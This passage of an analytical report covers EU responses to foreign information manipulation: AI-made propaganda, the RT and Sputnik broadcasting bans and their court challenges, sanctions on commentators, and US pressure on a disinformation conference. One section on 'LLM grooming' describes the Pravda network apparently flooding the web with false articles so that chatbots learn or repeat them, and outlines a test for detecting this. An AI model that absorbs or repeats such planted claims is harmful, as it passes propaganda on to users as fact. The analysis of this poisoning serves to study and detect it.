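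Paperwall, a larger network of imitation news sites, added 108 domains in 2025, expanding to 40 new countries and 15 new languages. The EEAS includes it in its case study on Chinese uses of AI but concedes that there is no clear evidence that language models translate the articles. The translations are poor and appear within hours of the originals, which suggests automation. Older translation software could explain this, so Paperwall is weak evidence for an AI revolution.

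### Reach and persuasion

The EEAS concluded that much of the AI material of 2025 was of low quality and that attackers preferred quantity. In February 2025, Viginum had reached a similar judgement on Russian operations in general. It considered their reach relatively limited despite the money and staff behind them, and blamed technical mistakes and poor content. AI can correct some of those faults, such as bad grammar, but fluent writing does not bring readers to a website that nobody visits.

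Both bodies mostly infer impact from visibility and engagement, which don't show whether anybody changed their mind. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show AI-generated propaganda to one randomly chosen group and other material to another, and then compare their opinions. Most of these operations were found to reach so few people that even a persuasive text would matter little. Whether the material persuades people could matter most in the case of Storm-1516.

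Viginum's account also supports the 2024 warning about alarm. It attributes the success of some Overload operations mainly to the media attention they received. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, one of the Russian companies behind Doppelganger, suggest that its founder profited from public exposure because it let him exaggerate his influence over foreign audiences. The scholar Thomas Rid, whom the SGDSN quotes, argues that the company mainly aimed to persuade Russian officials that it was effective and so win contracts.

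This is awkward for politicians who want to warn the public. In his January 2024 speech, Borrell said that strategically ignoring an incident was "maybe the most important" response. A general warning about AI can make journalists more willing to treat an obscure fake as news, even if the warning doesn't publicise any particular one.

### LLM grooming

In his speech, Borrell treated AI as a tool for making content. Since then, analysts have begun to worry about attempts to manipulate AI systems themselves. One method is LLM grooming, in which an operator floods the web with false material so that chatbots learn or repeat it. Chatbots could pick up this material when a developer collects web pages to train a model, or later, when they search the web to answer a question.

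The main suspect is Portal Kombat, also called the Pravda network, which is aligned with Russia and poses as a news aggregator. In 2025 it published more than 3.6 million articles on 101 websites, or about 10,000 a day. Some of its sites target small audiences, such as the Basque Country, and the EEAS doubts that it can reach them. Publishing so much for so few apparent readers would make more sense if the articles were meant for machines. But the operators may publish so much simply because it costs them almost nothing, or to impress whoever pays them.

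Kallas wrote in her foreword that operators are grooming language models. In the body of the same report, the analysts wrote only that Portal Kombat "is suspected" of doing so. The volume of articles is well documented, but the intention to influence language models is inferred, and whether the operators have succeeded is a separate question. Low engagement with the articles does not show that they failed, because a chatbot can pick up a page that no human has read.

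A direct test would ask several chatbots about the network's false claims and record whether they repeat the claims, reject them or cite the network's pages. It would need to cover both well-known subjects and obscure ones, where a search may find few other sources. If a chatbot repeated a claim only when the question closely followed the network's wording, few ordinary users would see it. Researchers would also have to check whether the claim had appeared elsewhere, since a chatbot could have taken it from a Russian state agency whose articles Portal Kombat had copied.

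## Broadcasting bans and sanctions, and the free speech objections

Sanctions restrict speech more directly than anything else in the FIMI Toolbox. While Borrell was High Representative, the Council banned Russian outlets from broadcasting in the EU, sanctioned people behind Doppelganger and created a legal framework for punishing Russian hybrid activities, including information manipulation. The first listings under that framework came after he left office.

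| Date | What the Council did | High Representative |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Banned content from RT and Sputnik | Borrell |
| June 2022 | Added three outlets and prohibited advertising in the banned content | Borrell |
| July 2023 | Listed seven people and five entities over Doppelganger | Borrell |
| October 2024 | Adopted a sanctions framework for Russian hybrid activities | Borrell |
| December 2024 | Made the first listings under the framework | Kallas |
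| May 2025 | Listed the journalist Hüseyin Doğru | Kallas |
| December 2025 | Listed the commentator Jacques Baud | Kallas |

### What the Council prohibited

The Council banned RT and Sputnik on 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion. It adopted a foreign policy decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union and a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which made the ban binding on companies across the EU. A regulation of this kind needs a joint proposal from the High Representative and the Commission. Borrell therefore shared responsibility for the ban, although the ministers in the Council made the decision.

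The ban, as quoted in the General Court's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), forbids "operators" to broadcast "any content" from the listed outlets or help anyone else to do so, whether through cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms or apps. This covers an RT weather forecast as well as a programme defending the invasion. The first list consisted of Sputnik and five editions of RT, which Euronews (2022) identifies as the English, British, German, French and Spanish editions.

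The Council made the July 2023 listing under a sanctions regime it had created in 2014 against people who undermine Ukraine's territorial integrity. The regime freezes the assets of those listed, forbids anyone in the EU to give them money and bars listed individuals from entering the EU. In January 2024, Borrell described the targets as the people and organisations responsible for Recent Reliable News, which he called "a factory of lies".

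The October 2024 framework came closest to the sanctions mechanism Borrell had promised Parliament in March 2022, but the Council adopted it less than two months before he left office. It covers sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference as well as information manipulation, and carries the same asset freezes and travel bans.

### "Protecting the freedom of expression"

At the February 2023 conference, Borrell said the ban on RT and Sputnik was not an attack on free speech: "we are just protecting the freedom of expression". He called the outlets a Kremlin weapon that destroys people's ability to understand what is going on. He also accused Russia of flooding the information space so that nobody could hear other voices. If that happens, silencing the source may leave the public freer to speak and to listen.

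The argument requires evidence that the banned outlets had the power to bias their audiences' choices. It also has no obvious limit, because a domestic newspaper that misleads its readers biases their choices too, yet Borrell never proposed to ban one.

In January 2024 Borrell was more cautious, warning against "slipping into censorship" and inventing a "Ministry of Truth". He said authoritarian governments claim their disinformation laws protect public order or national security, then use them to suppress dissidents. But the Council had justified the RT ban as a response to a threat to the EU's "public order and security". Since democratic and authoritarian governments can give the same reason for a ban, the reason alone doesn't show whether the ban is protection or censorship. Borrell asked where the border lay and called the balance delicate, but he didn't propose a test for telling the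 two apart.

The EEAS's own definition of FIMI suggests a partial answer to these objections, which is to punish deceptive behaviour and leave opinions alone. The Doppelganger listing fits this approach well, because somebody who copies a newspaper's website deceives readers about who is speaking, regardless of the article's content. RT fits less well, since it broadcasts under its own name. Borrell blurred the distinction in the same speech when he said that the EU had built a legal framework "to sanction people who disseminate false information", because such a rule requires somebody to decide what is false.

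A test would also have to cover procedure: whether an independent body decides, whether the accused can reply beforehand and whether the measure ends. RT France raised these questions in court a week after the ban.

### A ban by ministers

Courthouse News reports that RT France employed 116 journalists in France. RT France's lawyer, Emmanuel Piwnica, told the judges that a link with "the other camp" did not justify banning a broadcaster. The General Court, which hears such challenges before any appeal to the Court of Justice, dismissed the action on 27 July 2022. A panel of fifteen judges decided the case in under five months.

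The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022), a press release, outlines the reasoning on the RT France ban. The judges held that the Council has wide latitude in foreign policy and could treat state-funded war propaganda as part of a threat to peace. France's media regulator could also act against broadcasters, but this did not prevent the Council from acting, and the Council could impose one ban across the EU. The judges also held that the Council did not have to hear RT France first, because war had just broken out and a ban that followed a long exchange of letters might have come too late.

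The judges accepted that the ban interfered with freedom of expression. They then checked whether it met the four conditions for such a restriction, which must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the freedom intact, serve a general interest and be proportionate. The media law scholars Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof criticise the judgment in detail in *RT France v. Council* (2022).

In considering whether the ban respected the essence of freedom of expression, the judges relied on the fact that it was temporary and reversible. RT France could still do research and interviews and broadcast outside the EU. In assessing proportionality, they first looked for evidence of Russian control. The channel's parent company was funded entirely by the Russian state budget, and RT France had not shown any rules that guaranteed its editorial independence.

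The judges then examined what RT France had broadcast. Contributors had called the invasion "defensive" and a "special military operation", and one article claimed that jihadist groups had arrived on the Ukrainian side of the front. Other guests disagreed at times, but the judges did not think this balanced the coverage. They also ruled out milder measures because banning only certain content would have been practically impossible and a warning banner would have had limited effect. They cited the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war.

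Borrell welcomed the ruling, saying there was "no place in the EU for manipulation justifying Russia's war of aggression". Two years later, in the EEAS blog post *Fighting foreign interference to protect our democracy*, published before the June 2024 elections, he called exposing facts to citizens "the best instrument" against deception. That is hard to reconcile with the case for a total ban, which depended on warnings being too weak.

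Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof object above all that government ministers took a media outlet off the air without a court order. EU judges have to give freedom of expression the same meaning as the European Court of Human Rights does, a separate court in Strasbourg. The EU's General Court relied heavily on a Strasbourg ruling that had upheld the closure of a Moldovan broadcaster. But in Moldova an independent specialist regulator had made the decision and the broadcaster could comment beforehand, while RT France had neither safeguard.

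They also criticize the judges for never discussing prior restraint, a ban that stops speech before publication. In *Association Ekin v. France*, the Strasbourg court had rejected a French law that let a minister ban publications of foreign origin with too little court review. In another case, it had called the blocking of whole media outlets an "extreme measure" because it removes lawful material along with the unlawful. EU law also does not define propaganda, so an outlet cannot easily know when its content qualifies.

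The urgency argument partly answers this for March 2022, when many governments expected a short war, but it does not explain why the Council could not organise a hearing before later extensions. The Council extended the ban by six months on 26 July 2022, the day before the judgment, when RT France had been off the air for nearly five months. Elvinger Hoss' *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis* (2022) noted further extensions by December, and the ban, though formally reversible, was still in force in July 2026.

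### Internet providers and a donation-funded website

Three Dutch internet providers, A2B Connect, BIT and Freedom Internet, brought their own challenge in May 2022. *Dutch coalition of ISPs and media organisations initiate proceedings against EU Council* (Ó Fathaigh, 2022) reports that the Dutch Association of Journalists and a Dutch press freedom fund supported them. Privacy-Web's *Europese rechter wijst nietigheidsactie over EU contentblokkade voor ISPs af* also lists the European Federation of Journalists and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom as supporters. The coalition warned against restricting fundamental rights under the guise of protecting them, a direct answer to Borrell's defence of the ban.

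The providers argued that the Council was regulating media content in the name of foreign policy. They said they would have to filter all traffic on their networks for RT material, regardless of who had posted it or why. They also pointed out that disinformation and propaganda are not in themselves unlawful, a difficulty Borrell had described to Parliament in 2021.

Borrell's office defended the ban in court as well as in speeches, joining the case on the Council's side in January 2023. The General Court dismissed the action on 26 March 2025, four months after he had left, largely applying its reasoning from the RT France case. The judges held that the ban left the essence of the freedom to pass on information intact because it affected only a small number of outlets. The cost of filtering might affect the freedom to run a business, but the providers had not invoked that freedom.

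The judges also addressed the providers' complaint that the ban had become permanent. The ban may last until Russia ends its aggression and until Russia and its outlets stop their propaganda against the EU. The judges read this to mean that the ban must end as soon as either the war or the propaganda stops. They would not consider the later extensions, because they had to judge the regulations by the facts at the time of adoption. They therefore rejected the complaint about the ban's duration without ruling on whether three years was too long.

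A German case extended the ban well beyond broadcasters and internet companies. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken charged three people who had put RT Germany videos on a free, public website. The site had raised €60,000 in donations, according to Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets operator in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026). The German court asked whether such people counted as "operators".

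On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice replied that they could be. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-67/25* (2026) explains that the term covers anyone responsible for making the content available, directly or indirectly, paid or unpaid, regardless of the amount or duration. Global Sanctions notes that the ruling departs from the Commission's own guidance. The ruling closes an easy way round the ban, since Russia could otherwise rely on volunteers. But Borrell had defended the ban as a sanction against "the Kremlin's mouthpieces", and private individuals can now be convicted of a crime for reposting a video, even if no Russian official asked them to.

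### Audiences, leaks and retaliation

The General Court upheld the ban without measuring whether it worked. In the RT France case, it asked only whether the Council could reasonably expect the ban to protect public order and democratic debate. The Dutch providers argued that nobody had proved the ban substantially reduced disinformation about the war, and that people could still reach the banned content. The court again found it enough that the measures were capable of achieving their aims.

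Some RT material still gets past the ban. The Saarbrücken defendants reposted RT videos on an ordinary website. In October 2026 EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that the campaign group Alliance4Europe was suing Meta over the costs of a dispute about content from RT's German service. These cases don't show how many people see the material. A proper estimate would have to compare RT's audience before and after the ban, including traffic to copies of its sites, which change address to escape blocking. It would also have to check whether former viewers moved to other pro-Russian sources.

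Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof call the threat speculative because RT France and the other banned outlets had limited distribution and impact in most EU countries. They add that national regulators had already withdrawn licences where the impact was more obvious. If the audience was that small, the ban prevented little harm but also deprived few viewers of channels they watched.

Russia moved some of its effort to places the ban does not reach. The first EEAS report suggested that Russia had turned to its embassies for distribution. Borrell acknowledged that the banned outlets remained available in the Sahel, and described Cairo airport as "full of advertising" for RT's Arabic service.

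Russia also retaliated. Arab News' *Russian anger after EU court upholds ban on RT* (2022) reports that the Kremlin vowed to restrict Western media further after the July 2022 judgment. In June 2024, weeks after the EU banned four more outlets, Russia blocked 81 media outlets from EU countries. Russians lost access to reporting they needed more than French viewers needed RT. But Moscow was already closing independent Russian media, so it might have blocked many of the European outlets anyway.

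### From outlets to commentators

The Council first used the October 2024 framework on 16 December 2024, two weeks after Kallas took over from Borrell. It sanctioned 16 people and three entities, including a Russian military intelligence unit and people it linked to Doppelganger. Borrell had described similar targets, namely Russian officials, agents and contractors.

The EU later extended its sanctions to people who live in the EU and speak under their own names. In May 2025 the Council sanctioned Hüseyin Doğru, a Berlin journalist who founded the online outlet red. It said his company had close ties to Russian state media and that he spread false information to create discord in Germany. Doğru denies working for Russia, and his supporters say the EU is punishing him for covering pro-Palestinian protests.

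In December 2025 the Council sanctioned Jacques Baud, a former Swiss intelligence officer living in Brussels. It described him as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda who appeared regularly on pro-Russian programmes, and cited his claim that Ukraine had engineered its own invasion to join NATO.

If the Council can prove the link between Doğru's company and Russian state media, it has evidence of a hidden sponsor, which is the kind of deception FIMI is meant to describe. But its stated case against Baud depends mostly on what he said and where he said it. A person can sincerely hold and openly state his claim about Ukraine, even if it is absurd. Punishing him for it comes close to judging what is true, which Borrell had said no authority should do.

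The procedural objection to the RT ban is also more serious for sanctions on individuals. Ministers impose an asset freeze without a trial, and it can leave a person unable to use a bank account or accept a fee, though national authorities can release money for basic needs. Because the Council names these people individually, they can challenge their listings in the General Court, but the freeze normally applies while the case is pending. Borrell had left office before either listing, but he had argued for sanctions on people who spread disinformation, and the framework dates from his term.

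### Washington's charge of censorship

European lawyers and journalists object mainly to bans and sanctions, but the administration of US President Donald Trump objects to much more. Jahangir and Fleck (2026), in *Disinformation Conference in Europe Caught Up in Transatlantic Politics*, describe how American conservatives had for years accused disinformation researchers of helping governments and platforms censor people. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, this view became policy, and his administration regularly attacked the European approach.

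*Suppression by Compliance* (2026), a commentary by Tauno Tõhk for the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, reports that Trump signed an order ending federal funding for disinformation research on the first day of his second term. The State Department then closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. A year earlier, Borrell had presented the United States as a partner with whom the EU had agreed common standards.

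The US government also imposed visa restrictions on foreigners it accuses of taking part in censorship. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a Brussels non-profit, says travel bans targeted the leaders of HateAid, the Global Disinformation Index and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, three groups that work on online hate or disinformation. According to Tõhk, US courts have paused the visa restrictions on disinformation researchers.

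The charge is strongest against the RT ban, which the General Court treated as an interference with freedom of expression, and against the listing of Baud. It is much weaker against the EEAS's ordinary work, because recording an incident or publishing a report on a network of fake accounts does not stop anyone from speaking. Washington's remedy of barring researchers from the United States because of their work also puts pressure on speech, so it is partly open to the same charge.

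### The Vilnius conference

The dispute reached the EEAS directly in October 2026. The EEAS, Lithuania, Canada and France sponsored EU DisinfoLab's annual conference, #Disinfo2026, held in Vilnius on 7 and 8 October. Just before it opened, somebody taped over the logos of the EEAS, Lithuania and Canada.

Two sessions had angered Washington. One was titled "The US as a FIMI threat: recognise, adapt, resist". Its speakers were a former CIA official and two researchers from the United States, according to Daily Baltic's *US pressure prompts Lithuania, Canada and EU service to drop support* (2026). In the other, lawyers assessed the threat from US entry bans on Europeans. In a cable seen by Politico, the State Department asked American embassies to raise concerns and find out whether governments agreed with calling the United States a FIMI actor. InternetUA's *ЄС, Канада та Литва відкликали підтримку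 конференції з дезінформації під тиском США* (2026) adds that the embassies were to do this orally, not in writing. The State Department also complained in the cable of a "false equivalence" with Russia and China that obscured what those two countries were doing.

The EEAS told Jahangir and Fleck that it had removed its logo "in view of the content of the program", because the organisers had framed some discussions in ways that did not match the EU's official positions. It did not mention American pressure. It said it still supported free and open discussion, and its staff presented their research at the conference as planned. It was unclear whether the EEAS withdrew any money. The EEAS gave the same objection as Washington, after Washington had complained, though a diplomatic service may reasonably avoid sponsoring a panel that calls an ally a threat.

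Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US pressure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament and NGOs were angry about the withdrawal, which they said undermined the EU's own defence of civil society. Borrell faced a similar accusation over China in April 2020, but this one concerns the EEAS under his successor.

Tõhk goes further and argues that the pressure was itself a form of information manipulation. He points out that the EEAS's 2026 threat report had described how China uses threats and incentives to silence critics and make others censor themselves. He concedes that a single incident seldom proves suppression, and bases his argument on a pattern of American measures at home and abroad.

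Whether that makes the United States a FIMI actor depends on the EEAS's definition, which does not exempt allies but does require manipulative behaviour. A visa ban or a diplomatic complaint can be coercive without deceiving anyone. If coercion is enough when China uses it, the EEAS would need to explain why the same standard should not apply to the United States.

Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher and former Biden administration official, concluded that states should not control the programme of such events. American officials also contacted France, but it kept its name on the banner, and representatives of Norway, Poland and Romania stayed on the programme.
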